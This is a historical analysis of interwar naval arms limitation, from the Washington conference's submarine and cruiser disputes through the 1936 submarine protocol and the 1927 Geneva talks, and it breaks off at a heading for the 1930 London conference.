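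De Bon said at once that any submarine limit below 90,000 tons would wreck the French programme. On 28 December Sarraut delivered the final answer from Paris. France could not accept less than 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary craft, and its delegation had no authority to concede anything. (Douglas prints 350,000 for the second figure, perhaps through confusion with France's earlier claim in battleships, but press cables sent from Washington that day give 330,000.) The submarine figure was nearly three times the existing French submarine fleet and equalled the share Hughes had first proposed for Britain. The figure for other auxiliaries was 73 percent of Britain's proposed share, whereas France had just accepted a third of Britain's tonnage in capital ships.

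Hughes said that if France had 90,000 tons of submarines, Britain and the United States would have to enlarge their own forces greatly, and that nobody could call the result limitation. Balfour asked why a battle fleet of 175,000 tons needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for it and protect it. He concluded that France meant them for use against merchant ships. Later that day the delegates "agreed to disagree".

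France's refusal ended any chance of a submarine limit at Washington, but the American attachment to fixed ratios had left little room for compromise. De Bon had met Roosevelt on 21 December and guessed that the United States would want about 60,000 tons. Roosevelt expected France to ask for at least as much, and thought a figure that high would amount to no reduction. He was already prepared to give up on limiting submarines and settle for an agreement on capital ships. Pratt was firmer still, and on 27 December he called the ratio "the Big Thing of this conference" and offered to resign if the United States departed from it. He feared that any extra tonnage for one power would become a precedent for the others.

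Some commentators cited in *Submarines* thought it better to leave submarine numbers unlimited, because governments without a quota would build only what they could afford, while those with one might feel obliged to build up to it. Lee had made a similar complaint about the first American plan, which would have allowed most of the five powers to expand their submarine fleets.

### From free submarines to free cruisers

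Britain argued that if France could build as many submarines as it liked, Britain had to be free to build whatever could hunt them. Destroyers and cruisers could protect merchant ships against submarines, so Britain could accept no limit on either. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the report of New Zealand's delegate, gives the British figures behind this argument. On average, only nine or ten German submarines had operated near Britain's coasts at any one time, yet Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels to deal with them.

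These numbers are a good reason not to limit small anti-submarine craft, but a much weaker reason not to limit cruisers. Balfour himself gave the credit to Britain's fishing population and the navy's auxiliary craft. Three thousand such vessels are very different from a few dozen cruisers with 8-inch guns, which navies wanted mainly for fighting other surface ships. The powers could have limited the tonnage of large cruisers and left small vessels free. The British delegates did not offer to treat the two separately, and their government's private instructions suggest why.

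Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, sent Balfour a secret dispatch at about the time of the first pleas to abolish the submarine. It became public only when Churchill mentioned it in the House of Commons in 1930. He praised the attempt at abolition but saw very little chance of success. If it failed, the delegation was to insist "at all costs" on complete freedom in the number and type of ships below about 10,000 tons, even if that meant a complete rupture. His reasons were France's freedom to build a great submarine fleet and the submarines and cruisers of other powers.

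The dispatch therefore tied British freedom in cruisers to the survival of the submarine, and a French agreement to keep only 31,500 tons of submarines would not have met its terms. Balfour took the same line in a letter to Hughes on 27 December, the day before the French refusal. He wrote that Britain would still need to prepare against submarines if their numbers were only reduced, so he could accept no limit on anti-submarine vessels. Douglas points out that this term could cover almost anything except capital ships, carriers and the fleet's support ships. Britain had wanted freedom in cruisers since 15 November, before France had asked for any submarine tonnage at the conference.

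Britain would probably have resisted a ratio in cruisers even if the other powers had agreed to abolish submarines, though none of these documents is conclusive. Churchill's first reason would have disappeared, but Britain's trade routes would have been just as long, and Japan and the United States could still have built cruisers. France's demand gave the British a public reason for a position they already held.

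### Interest and price as explanations

Each government's position suited its own fleet and geography. Britain, which depended on imports, wanted no submarines and as many cruisers as it chose to build. Salmond noted that the French limit on battleships did not require France to scrap a ship. France also insisted on keeping submarines free of limits. American officers wanted submarines for the Pacific, Japan wanted a cheap defence for its islands, and Italy cared most about equality with France. On this reading, governments chose the categories whose limits would hurt their rivals more than themselves, and price had little to do with the choice. Douglas, drawing on Raymond Buell's early book about the conference, thinks France conceded on capital ships partly to strengthen its later demands for auxiliaries.

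Douglas ends with the general lesson that a meaningful limit on a weapon is doubtful where the weapon serves a nation's interests. As stated, this is too broad, because battleships served national interests too, and the United States agreed to stop building them even though it was building more than anyone else. An explanation based on interests also has to account for why the main powers' interests coincided on battleships but clashed on submarines.

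The price of battleships did much to decide which powers mattered in the negotiations over them. A building race was so expensive that Britain, the United States and Japan could all gain by stopping together, and no other country could take their place. Hughes relied on this when he told the French ambassador that the three powers still able to build had to agree first. France asked for ten new battleships, but the other delegates had little reason to expect it to build them, and it dropped the claim within a few days.

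France's threat to build submarines was easier to believe than a threat to build battleships. The full French demand meant nearly 60,000 tons of new boats, which, at two or three times a battleship's price per ton, would have cost roughly as much as three to five battleships. But a single boat was cheap, so France could order a few each year and stop when it liked, and even a third of the programme would have worried Britain. This gave France a bargaining position in submarines that it did not have in battleships.

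Carriers also fit the argument from price, since they were large and expensive. Salmond, who uses "auxiliary" broadly, names them as the only auxiliary ships to which the conference managed to apply a ratio. But few admirals depended on carriers yet, so limiting them also went against few established interests, and the case does little to show which of the two explanations is right.

Large cruisers are a better test. They were also expensive, and as late as 1927 only the five powers had them. If price had decided which ships were limited, the five could have limited cruiser numbers at Washington as they limited battleships. They did not, because Britain would not accept it, so the result reflects interest rather than price.

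If price decided who had to agree, a limit on submarines would also have needed the consent of small navies. Schanzer and Sarraut both argued against abolition on this ground. Yet when Hughes turned from abolition to tonnage, Italy named a figure it would accept on condition of equality with France, and did not mention waiting for Spain or Greece. Japan also named a figure. The argument about absent states may still have been sincere, since a country that gives up all its submarines has more to fear from a neighbour that keeps six than a country that still has thirty. But the limit on tonnage failed because the five powers disagreed among themselves, not because other states were absent.

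One smaller state, the Netherlands, asked for a large allotment of submarine tonnage, although it had been invited only to the Pacific talks. Douglas puts the request at 45,000 tons, more than France, Italy or Japan possessed. The Dutch had no reason to ask unless they thought a limit on submarines might apply to them, and there is no sign that they or any other state outside the naval talks made such a request about battleships.

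Roosevelt foresaw "trouble at once" with France if the Dutch got their tonnage, because France would use any departure from the ratio to ask for more. He wrote that Britain's real fear of France came from submarines, and that the two countries could quickly agree if that question were out of the way. He advised the State Department to put the Dutch request aside and hold to the ratio of the three main powers. The Dutch could not have stopped a treaty among the five, but their request mattered to Roosevelt because granting it would have made France's harder to refuse.

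Price therefore explains fairly well why three governments could settle the future of the battleship, but it explains less of what happened to smaller ships. France could afford to keep building submarines without an agreement, but it would not have quarrelled with Britain over them if Britain had not depended on merchant ships.

### The Root rules

The delegates could not agree on how many submarines a navy could have, so they tried to agree on rules for using them. On 28 December, Elihu Root, an American delegate and former Secretary of State, read out three resolutions. The first restated the existing law. A warship had to order a merchant ship to stop for a search before capturing it, could attack only if the ship refused, and could not destroy it before placing the crew and passengers in safety. A submarine that could not follow these rules had to let the ship go. The second resolution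 declared that submarines could not in practice attack commerce without breaking such rules, and prohibited their use as commerce destroyers. Under the third, an officer who broke the rules could stand trial as if for piracy, even if he had acted under orders.

De Bon, with Italian and Japanese support, wanted to send the resolutions to a group of jurists. Root replied that he would not let "a committee of lawyers" bury them. On 30 December the debate became an open quarrel between Britain and France. Lee produced an article by an officer named Castex from the January 1920 issue of *Revue Maritime*, a French naval journal. According to Lee, Castex had written that the Germans were absolutely justified in resorting to unrestricted submarine warfare, and that the submarine would at last overthrow Britain's naval power. Lee expected France to repudiate this, and said it could do so effectively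 only by adopting Root's resolutions.

De Bon called the article a "monstrosity", described its author as a man of letters, and formally disowned it in the name of the French navy. One officer's article was weak evidence of what the French government intended. Lee had better evidence in de Bon's own words. A week earlier, de Bon had recommended that nations with weak navies attack merchant ships, though only within the laws of humanity.

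The delegates adopted the resolutions in amended form on 5 and 6 January 1922. In Root's draft, the five powers assented to the prohibition on attacking commerce and invited all other nations to adhere. Hughes took this to mean it would bind nobody until the rest of the world had accepted it. Balfour had the text changed to bind the five among themselves at once. Italy and Japan resisted his reading of the prohibition, and Japan raised the question of submarines used for blockade. Roosevelt overheard Sarraut tell de Bon that he would gladly keep quiet and let the Italians and Japanese fight France's battles.

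In the finished treaty, one article set out how a submarine commander could lawfully stop a merchant ship, and another seemed to forbid him to act against merchant ships at all. Schanzer had noticed the conflict early on. Root explained that the first article stated existing law and the other proposed to change it, but the treaty did not include his explanation. Rules on use, unlike limits on tonnage, were of little value unless every country with submarines accepted them, so this treaty included an invitation for all other civilised powers to join, and the naval treaty did not.

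Roosevelt persuaded Hughes to keep the rules out of the naval treaty because they dealt with international law and the treaty dealt with ships. They went into a separate treaty with a ban on poison gas. Root privately told the chairman of the General Board that he had designed the rules to respond to public feeling about German conduct in the war. Pratt thought they would not work and compared them to American Prohibition, as a law forced on people who would not want it when the time came. Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the war, expected any nation facing defeat to use its submarines whatever the public thought.

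The separate treaty needed ratification by all five powers. The United States, Britain, Japan and Italy ratified it, but France, whose delegates had signed it, did not, so it never came into force.

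## Total tonnage or separate categories: the French alternative, 1926–1936

The Washington treaty limited France's battleships but not its submarines. In 1926 the League's Preparatory Commission began drafting a treaty to limit all armed forces. France proposed one total tonnage for each navy, which each government could divide among types of ship as it liked. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted a separate limit for each type.

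The Commission was much larger than the group that had negotiated at Washington. Toynbee (1929), in *Survey of International Affairs 1928*, lists the members of the League's Council, three big states outside the League (the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union), and six others with a special interest in disarmament, among them Finland, Yugoslavia and the Netherlands. Argentina, Chile and Greece received invitations later. Briand objected in 1927 to five navies settling the future of light vessels by themselves. They could not do so in the Commission, but its naval talks still broke down over a disagreement among the same five.

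### One total for a whole navy

Much of the argument was about submarines, often even when delegates did not mention them. In the Commission's naval sub-committee in 1926, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, France held that unlimited submarine tonnage was essential to its security, and Italy supported France. A single limit on total tonnage suited the French position because it formally favoured no type of ship but would have let a government use its whole allowance for submarines.

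The Manawatu Times' *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927) reports a debate held that April. Joseph Paul-Boncour, for France, wanted a single tonnage total so that his country could arrange its smaller ships to suit its special needs. Sato, for Japan, preferred categories but opposed fixing the size of the ships in each. The Swedish delegate suggested a total for every nation, categories only for the great powers, and advance publication of all building programmes. His plan would have let small navies keep the free choice that France wanted.

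If a weaker navy is allowed 105,000 tons and a stronger one 315,000, and both build only 35,000-ton battleships, the weaker has three ships and the stronger nine. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had argued during the First World War that when all the ships on each side can fire at all the ships on the other, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. The weaker fleet would then have a third of the stronger fleet's tonnage but only a ninth of its strength (9 against 81). In a fight to the finish, the stronger side would win with the equivalent of √(81 − 9), or about eight and a half ships, still afloat. Real battles don't follow the formula exactly, but the weaker navy would get very little fighting strength for its tonnage.

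If it builds 1,000-ton submarines instead, it can have 105, more than the ninety that Admiral de Bon had called the minimum at Washington. If a third are at sea at any time, that is 35 boats. Nine or ten German boats had been enough to occupy three thousand British vessels. The stronger navy would have to respond, and a hundred 1,000-ton destroyers would use up the tonnage of nearly three of its nine battleships.

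Separate limits would prevent this. If the weaker navy's 105,000 tons were divided into 70,000 for battleships, 20,000 for cruisers and destroyers, and 15,000 for submarines, it would have two battleships and at most fifteen submarines, and its rival could plan for that number. Under a single total, the rival would have to prepare for anywhere from zero to 105 submarines.

Cost would have limited the weaker navy's choice even under a single tonnage total. If submarines cost two or three times as much per ton as battleships, 105 of them would cost as much as six to nine battleships, and a state that could afford that would hardly be a weak naval power. But a government could spread the cost over many years. A submarine lasted about thirteen years, so building eight a year would eventually produce and maintain the whole force, and even four a year would worry a country that imported its food.

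The Spectator (1928) made the same point, noting that a weak naval power could use its whole tonnage for submarines. It defended categories because each country had its own needs, which no single formula could cover. That is an odd argument for categories, since France defended the single total for the same reason. Countries with different needs might want different mixes of ships, and a separate limit on every type gives them less room to choose.

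Britain also disliked the single total because it would let the Americans put most of their tonnage into capital ships, according to a 1928 newspaper report also headed *Naval Limitation*. A country with few trade routes to guard could concentrate on its battle fleet, while Britain had to spread the same tonnage around the world.

### The British offer of March 1928

By the end of its session in April 1927, the Commission had a draft treaty that set the rival French and British texts side by side. The Commission's Dutch president, Jonkheer Loudon, asked the governments to settle their differences privately. Britain and France also disagreed about armies. Britain wanted to count trained reservists toward an army's size, but France, which relied on conscription, did not.

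Sir Austen Chamberlain, the British Foreign Secretary, gave Briand a new plan from the Admiralty on 9 March 1928. The plan, which Toynbee prints, set separate limits for capital ships, carriers, large cruisers (7,000 to 10,000 tons), smaller surface ships and submarines, and exempted some small vessels. A state could transfer tonnage from a higher class to a lower one, but not out of capital ships or carriers. Submarines could not exceed a certain proportion of a state's total tonnage. Navies of up to 80,000 tons would have no classes.

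In the example above, the weaker navy could have moved some of its 20,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers into submarines, but none of its 70,000 tons of battleships. Britain was conceding the choice that France wanted, except for the ships where that choice mattered most to Britain.

It was much more generous to small navies. A state with 80,000 tons or less could apparently have used all of its tonnage for submarines, and 80,000 tons was about as much as the Rome conference of 1924 was reportedly ready to allow Spain or Brazil. The Admiralty evidently did not think that British security depended on how such states divided their fleets. This exemption would have been reckless if deciding the future of light vessels had really required the agreement of all the world's navies.

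### The Anglo-French understanding

The final bargain grew out of a suggestion by a French naval expert, Commandant Deleuze, who told a British admiral at Geneva in early June that limits on surface ships should apply only to those with guns above 6 inches. Britain had wanted to divide cruisers into two groups but had failed to persuade the Americans at the 1927 naval conference, and France was now offering to support the division. In July Briand added two conditions, that the great naval powers should have an equal maximum tonnage in large cruisers and in submarines, and that small submarines should be exempt from limits. Britain accepted both and told France that it would withdraw its objection on army reserves.

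*The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State* relayed the naval terms to Washington. *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State* added that ships outside the four listed classes would have no limit, which Chilton had left out.

| Type of ship | Proposed rule | Whom the rule suited |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, and carriers over 10,000 tons | The Washington limits, to be extended to other states | The five powers, which already had them |
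| Cruisers with guns above 6 inches and up to 8 inches | One maximum for every power, which would then declare its own lower figure | Britain, which had less need of large cruisers than the United States; France, which gained formal equality |
| Submarines over 600 tons | The same | France, which gained formal equality |
| Cruisers with guns of 6 inches or less, and destroyers | No limit | Britain, with its trade routes and overseas bases |
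| Submarines of 600 tons or less | No limit | France, and small navies with coastal boats |

The common maximum allowed fleets of different sizes. If it were 100,000 tons of large cruisers, Britain might declare 100,000 and Italy 30,000, and each would have to keep to its own figure until the treaty expired. But this scheme dropped the fixed ratio, which the Americans had defended stubbornly in 1921. Toynbee reports that many Americans suspected France of also wanting to end the battleship ratio when the Washington treaty came up for revision in 1931.

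The exemption for small submarines rested on the theory that they were defensive. A French communiqué, reported in the Auckland Star's *Doubts Set at Rest* (1928), stressed that France needed small, low-powered submarines to keep open its communications with North Africa. A submarine that could protect French ships in the western Mediterranean could also attack British ones there, so whether it was defensive depended more on its owner's intentions than on its capabilities. Britain's position had nevertheless changed greatly since 1921, when it offered to scrap all its submarines.

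The 600-ton line would also have exempted many of the small navies' submarines, including most Danish and Norwegian boats, though not Greece's 775-ton boat. The two governments could reduce the number of states the rule affected by choosing where to draw a line within a type of ship, even as more navies acquired that type. They still needed the other large navies to agree to the line.

### Why Washington refused

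The United States rejected the proposal on 28 September 1928. In its reply, parts of which are in TIME's *International Point Blank*, the American government objected that the plan limited the large cruisers that suited its needs but placed no limit on those with 6-inch guns, the most numerous fighting ships in the world. The American navy wanted big ships that could go a long way without refuelling because it had few bases abroad, whereas Britain could refuel small cruisers all over the world.

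Papers Past's *Turned Down*, a press cable on the same reply, gives two further objections. A country with a large merchant fleet could prepare its merchant ships in peacetime to carry 6-inch guns, which would add greatly to its strength if only larger guns were limited. And a submarine of less than 600 tons could do as much damage as a bigger one and carry a 5-inch gun. The Americans said they would gladly abolish submarines if all nations did so, but otherwise wanted a reasonable limit on submarine tonnage or numbers.

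The objection about cruisers is convincing. A treaty that limits the ships one party needs but not those another needs is a bad bargain for the first, whatever its effect on peace. The claim about submarines is overstated. A 600-ton boat carried less fuel and fewer torpedoes than a 1,500-ton one and could not have operated for long off the American coast, though it could have done a great deal of harm in the English Channel.

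In 1921 the American delegation read out a report that called for a large submarine force. Seven years later the American government offered to abolish submarines, but only if every other nation did too. It did not require unanimity for limits on submarine tonnage. Italy had taken much the same position on both questions at Washington.

London and Paris made things worse by telling the other three naval powers about the naval terms on 30 July but leaving out the concession on army reserves. An American newspaper published a leaked French circular in September. To the American public, Britain seemed to be reviving, with French support, a demand that the United States had already rejected. Italy also refused. It would not discuss navies separately from armies and air forces, and it still preferred a single tonnage total. It said it would accept any limit on its own forces, however low, as long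 as no other continental European power exceeded it. Japan agreed in principle. In November the minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that the compromise was "dead".

Lord Cecil, who had represented Britain on the Commission, had explained the thinking behind the talks in March 1928. He thought the big military nations were "principally concerned" with armies and the big maritime nations with navies, so each group should try to meet the other's wishes in its own field. Toynbee objected that Cecil was confusing concern with the power to obstruct. China had as much reason as Britain to care about naval limits, because it could not stop foreign warships from steaming hundreds of miles up its main river, but unlike Britain it could not have prevented an agreement.

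The events of 1928 support Toynbee's distinction and are evidence against the French note's 1927 prediction about which governments could make a treaty fail. The United States and Italy were enough to defeat the plan, and nobody had asked the smaller navies for their consent. Even Loudon, whose job was to find a text for every state, suggested in September 1928 that he meet the five naval powers separately.

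### The transfer compromise

When Washington rejected the Anglo-French plan, it had offered to let each power vary the tonnage in each class by an agreed percentage, provided that it deducted any increase in one class from another. In April 1929, according to a cable on Papers Past, the American delegate told the Commission that his government still thought categories the simplest and fairest method, but was inclined to accept a French plan for transfers. He did not agree to any tonnages. The naval clauses still had to wait because the Japanese and British delegates wanted time to study the American suggestion, as Gibson reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* when the session ended in May.

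At the London naval conference of 1930, France proposed a version with a numerical limit on transfers, according to a cable in Papers Past. Each power would declare a total tonnage and divide it among categories, and could then move perhaps 10 percent from one category to another after giving notice. In the earlier example, 10 percent of the battleship tonnage would be 7,000 tons, enough for seven more submarines. The weaker navy could then have 22 submarines instead of 15, still far fewer than 105.

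The Commission took the same approach in the draft convention it completed in December 1930, which appears in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932). Each state would accept a global tonnage, set out in one table, and declare in a second how it meant to divide that tonnage among categories. A third table would fix how far each category could grow through transfers and how much notice the state must give before laying down the ships. Navies with larger totals could transfer less tonnage.

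Navies of up to 100,000 tons, a figure given only as an illustration, would be free to transfer tonnage among types of surface ship. A small state could therefore turn a planned cruiser into destroyers, but it could not freely turn destroyers into submarines, which the British offer of March 1928 would apparently have allowed. Small navies took part in the negotiations throughout these years, but they ended with less freedom over submarines, the weapon Briand had said concerned them most, than Britain had once been ready to give them.

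They did get some provisions that suited them. The draft had a special definition of a capital ship for states whose largest ships did not exceed 8,000 tons, which fitted the coast-defence ships of Scandinavia. It exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less, and surface ships of up to 2,000 tons if they were no faster than 20 knots, had no torpedoes and carried only a few guns of moderate size.

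A ship of that kind could escort merchant ships and hunt submarines, which were slow under water. The draft therefore limited cruisers but not the kind of anti-submarine craft that Britain had said at Washington it needed. It dropped the 600-ton line of 1928 and exempted no submarine, however small. No submarine could exceed 2,000 tons.

France had obtained its global tonnage and Britain its categories, but the draft contained no figures to show how much either had conceded. Its tables list the states as A, B, C and D, beside empty columns. The size of the transfer allowance would determine whether the scheme became the French plan (if the allowance was large) or the British plan (if it was tiny), and the Commission left that decision to the conference it was preparing. Even without figures, Italy, Finland and Yugoslavia entered reservations to the article on global tonnage, and Germany to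 the whole naval chapter.

### Abolition again, 1932

The general disarmament conference opened at Geneva in February 1932 with about sixty states. Britain again proposed to abolish the submarine, and this time the United States did too. Germany agreed, since the Treaty of Versailles already barred it from having submarines. Italy offered to give up submarines if the others gave up battleships at the same time, but Britain and the United States wanted to keep theirs. Italy's offer was a fair test of the view that poorer navies relied on submarines to counter battleships. France and Japan defended the submarine, as they had at Washington.

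Smaller naval states also submitted their views. The League's conference papers include separate proposals from Spain, Turkey, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Argentina, and a Persian comment on the naval commission's report. Argentina also submitted a memorandum on capital ships. It owned two dreadnoughts and bordered two other countries that had them, so it had an obvious interest in the one type of ship that Briand had thought the five powers could settle among themselves.

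The naval commission could not agree on which ships were mainly offensive, and states tended to judge according to the fleets they had. In June President Hoover retreated from abolishing submarines to cutting their tonnage by a third, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for any navy. The conference adopted neither proposal. It broke up in 1934 without a convention, mainly because of the dispute between France and Germany over land armaments, so its failure is weak evidence about whether sixty states could have agreed on submarines. France and Japan would probably have blocked abolition anyway, as they had when only five states were negotiating.

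### The protocol of 1936

Governments had more success with rules about how submarines could be used. The 1930 London Naval Treaty contained a short article on attacks against merchant ships, which, unlike the tonnage limits, had no expiry date. France and Italy had not ratified the treaty, but on 6 November 1936 they joined the United States, Britain, Japan and several British dominions in signing a protocol that repeated the article word for word and invited all other states to accept it.

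The article kept Root's first rule, that submarines had to follow the same law as surface warships, and dropped his two harsher ones. It added that a merchant ship's own boats did not count as a place of safety for the people on board unless the weather and the nearness of land or another vessel made them safe. It did not require any navy to scrap submarines or forgo building them.

When war began in 1939, the protocol bound about 48 states, whereas the Washington treaty never had more than five parties. The protocol's parties included Germany, the Soviet Union, most of the smaller naval powers and landlocked Switzerland.

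Hardly any state outside the treaties could have upset the limit on owning battleships, but any state that already owned a submarine could immediately break a rule on how submarines were used. A belligerent would also have been reluctant to follow such a rule if its enemy had not accepted it. The rule's success therefore depended on every state that owned submarines or might buy them later, however small its navy.

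The protocol was also much easier to join. Signing did not restrict a government until it was at war. A government without submarines gave up nothing even then, and it gained some protection for its merchant ships. The long list of parties is therefore a poor measure of how much the protocol restrained anyone. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, against orders. Germany soon relaxed those orders step by step until its submarines were sinking merchant ships on sight. The United States, which had signed in 1936, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

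## Whether free cruisers and submarines undid the limit on battleships

Between the start of 1922 and April 1930, the five powers laid down 48 cruisers with 8-inch guns and about 150 submarines, none of which counted against their Washington limits. People have disagreed ever since about whether these vessels undid the limit on battleships.

Dudley Knox, a captain in the American navy, expected the unregulated weapons to undo the limit. In *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922), he argued that limiting battleships raised the value of whatever the treaty left free, such as cruisers, overseas bases and merchant ships that could carry guns, and that Britain led in all of these. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, argued more generally in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) that states that limit one kind of weapon may compete in another instead. *Five Arms Control Lessons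 for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) applies the argument to nuclear treaties and quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who thought the conference had ensured "a substantial increase in the size and armament of one important class of ship", the cruiser.

Others, such as Maurer and Maurer (2023) in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, stress that Britain, Japan and the United States agreed under the treaty to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships. That figure overstates what the treaty stopped, because many of the ships were near the end of their service lives. Hall (1982) reports in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that 15 of the 30 American ships on Hughes's original list were old pre-dreadnoughts, and 19 of the 23 British ones were also older ships.

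The three powers' later building is better evidence. In December 1922, Britain began the two battleships that the treaty allowed it. After that, none of the three laid down another capital ship until 1937, when the treaty had expired. France and Italy started a few from the end of 1932, mostly using tonnage that the treaty had allowed them since the 1920s. The first was a French reply to Germany's pocket battleships, so a state outside the treaty did eventually prompt a member to build, but only after ten years.

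### What the five powers built

The table runs to 22 April 1930, when the powers signed a new naval treaty in London. The submarine figures for Japan, France and Italy are approximate.

| Power | 8-inch-gun cruisers laid down, 1922 to April 1930 | Submarines laid down in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 (two of them for Australia) | 19 |
| United States | 10 | 3 |
| Japan | 12 | 33 |
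| France | 6 | 65 |
| Italy | 5 | 30 |

France, Japan and Italy had the smallest battleship allowances, and they laid down about 85 percent of the submarines. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes France and Japan as using the unrestricted types to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada's finding that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

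The American figure for submarines has little to do with the treaty, because the United States still had about a hundred boats from earlier programmes and no urgent need for more. Britain wanted cruisers for its trade routes and had as many battleships as anyone, so its lead in cruisers does not fit the idea of compensation either.

Knox's claim that cruisers would become more valuable is harder to test than the claim that navies would build more of them, but the way navies came to compare their fleets gives it some support. In 1926, by Hall's figures, the United States had 40 cruisers of all ages, built or under construction, totalling 334,560 tons, and Britain had 63, totalling 380,670 tons. Only two of the American ships were new 10,000-ton cruisers, while Britain was building eleven and Japan six. Supporters of a big navy in Congress treated this gap as a serious weakness, even though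 the American battle fleet was equal to Britain's.

### What the new competition cost

The cruiser race was much cheaper than the battleship race it is supposed to have replaced. In 1927 Time gave the price of a large cruiser as about $10 million. At that price, all 48 would have cost some $480 million, enough to buy twelve battleships at $40 million each. The British Admiralty alone had wanted eight new capital ships over two years, at a cost of £84 million. At Time's price, Britain's fifteen cruisers would have cost roughly £31 million.

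If submarines averaged a little over 1,000 tons and cost two or three times as much per ton as a battleship, they might have cost about as much in total as the cruisers. Even then, five navies would have spent about $1 billion on both over eight years. The fifteen capital ships that the United States was building in 1921 would probably have cost $600 million alone.

Naval budgets fell too. The American navy cost about $650 million in 1921, or 13 percent of federal spending, and about $320 million a year in the five years before the Geneva conference of 1927. British naval estimates fell from £84 million in 1921 to between £55 million and £61 million a year for most of the decade, and Japan's naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1924.

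The treaty caused only part of the drop in spending, since the British figure had already fallen from £157 million to £84 million in 1920, before anyone had called a conference. But spending stayed low while the yards were busy building cruisers, so the money saved on battleships cannot all have gone into other ships.

### What navies would have built without a treaty

French submarines are the easiest case, because the programme that Admiral de Bon defended at Washington was older than the treaty. France had also almost stopped building warships during the war and had many old ones to replace. Italy wanted to keep level with France, and would have had that reason to build submarines even if battleships had stayed unlimited.

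The evidence on cruisers is less clear. The United States had built none during the war, and every navy's older ones were wearing out. Large cruisers also predated the treaty. Britain's Hawkins class displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, and the first ship entered service in 1918. Japan was designing its first cruisers with guns of about 8 inches before the delegates reached Washington.

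The treaty probably affected the size of cruisers more than their number. Once every navy could build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, a captain in a smaller ship had to expect to meet an enemy ship built to those limits. British delegates argued this in 1927, warning that the upper limit would become the standard for all new cruisers unless the powers also agreed on a smaller type. Roskill's remark about size and armament is therefore easier to defend than the broader claim that the treaty moved the arms race from one type of ship to another.

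Costlow, who makes the broader claim, also argues that arms treaties mostly confirm what governments have already decided. In 1919, Britain had told its armed services to assume no great war for ten years. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, said there was no chance of completing the planned fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. These are good reasons to doubt that the full battleship race would have continued, but they undermine Costlow's argument about displacement. If governments were going to give up their battleships anyway, they would have built the cruisers without the treaty.

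He probably overstates how much they had already decided. In 1921 American yards were still building capital ships, and Britain had ordered more. Without a treaty, the most likely outcome was a slower battleship race, with somewhat fewer and smaller cruisers and about as many French submarines.

### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge called the Geneva conference partly to escape a cruiser programme he did not want. Congress had authorised eight large cruisers in 1924, and he omitted funding for the last three from his 1927 budget. Congress restored it, and in February 1927 supporters of a big navy tried to authorise ten more. Coolidge sent his invitations on 10 February.

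France and Italy declined to attend, although Italy told the British it might come if the Americans accepted equality between Italy and France as the basis for the talks. Britain, Japan and the United States met without them on 20 June.

The American delegates wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. This would have given Britain and the United States 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each. The British instead started from the number of ships they thought they needed. The Admiralty wanted five cruisers for every three battleships, which came to 25, and another 45 to protect trade. It expected twelve of the 45 to be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving about one for every 2,500 miles of the empire's 80,000 miles of trade routes. It applied the same method to the United States and Japan, using the amount of shipping each had at sea, and concluded that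 the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21.

The two sides were far apart. Seventy cruisers within 300,000 tons would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each. The Americans, who wanted bigger ships, could have built thirty 10,000-ton cruisers with the same tonnage.

Britain therefore proposed to ration the 10,000-ton cruisers by the Washington ratio and to restrict all later ones to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The American journal U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings complained that this would add to the value of Britain's forty or more liners and other large merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns. Hall notes that American suspicions were understandable because Britain itself had laid down fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns since 1922.

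On 5 July Admiral Hilary Jones, for the United States, said he could discuss up to 400,000 tons of cruisers if his country could have 25 of the largest size. This surprised Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State, whose government planned only 18. The next day the British announced that they wanted 70 cruisers. Kellogg had seen estimates of the British requirement ranging from 462,000 to 596,000 tons, and he said accepting them would make his government a "laughing stock".

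The delegates came closer to agreement than these figures suggest. In mid-July the British and Japanese worked out a plan that allowed Britain 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, plus a quarter more in ships past their normal replacement age. Britain would have twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan eight. William Bridgeman, the minister who led the British delegation, thought the Americans might accept it. But in London, Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, rejected the plan and would not accept American equality in every class of ship. The Cabinet called its delegates home to explain themselves.

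They returned to Geneva with a proposal for a combined 590,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans calculated that this would give Britain at least 426,000 tons of cruisers, and they refused to restrict any new cruiser to 6-inch guns. The conference ended on 4 August without a treaty. Lord Cecil, the other senior British delegate, resigned from the government in protest.

Time predicted that the powers could not seriously limit submarines without France and Italy. That may have been right, but it was never tested because the talks collapsed over cruisers first. Lawrence Douglas, writing for the Naval Submarine League, indirectly blames France, which was absent from the talks, arguing that Britain demanded so many cruisers because France was building so many submarines. The Admiralty's calculation is evidence against this, because it started from battleships, miles of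 trade route and merchant tonnage, and did not include the number of French submarines.

Britain and the United States would probably have disagreed about cruisers even if no other country had owned a submarine. The $10 million price of a cruiser kept the number of parties small, but two of the richest states still could not agree on how many each should have. The British had accepted equality in battleships in 1921, when the alternative was a race they expected to lose. In 1927 they led in cruisers, and several ministers preferred no treaty to one that gave up that lead.

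### London, 1930

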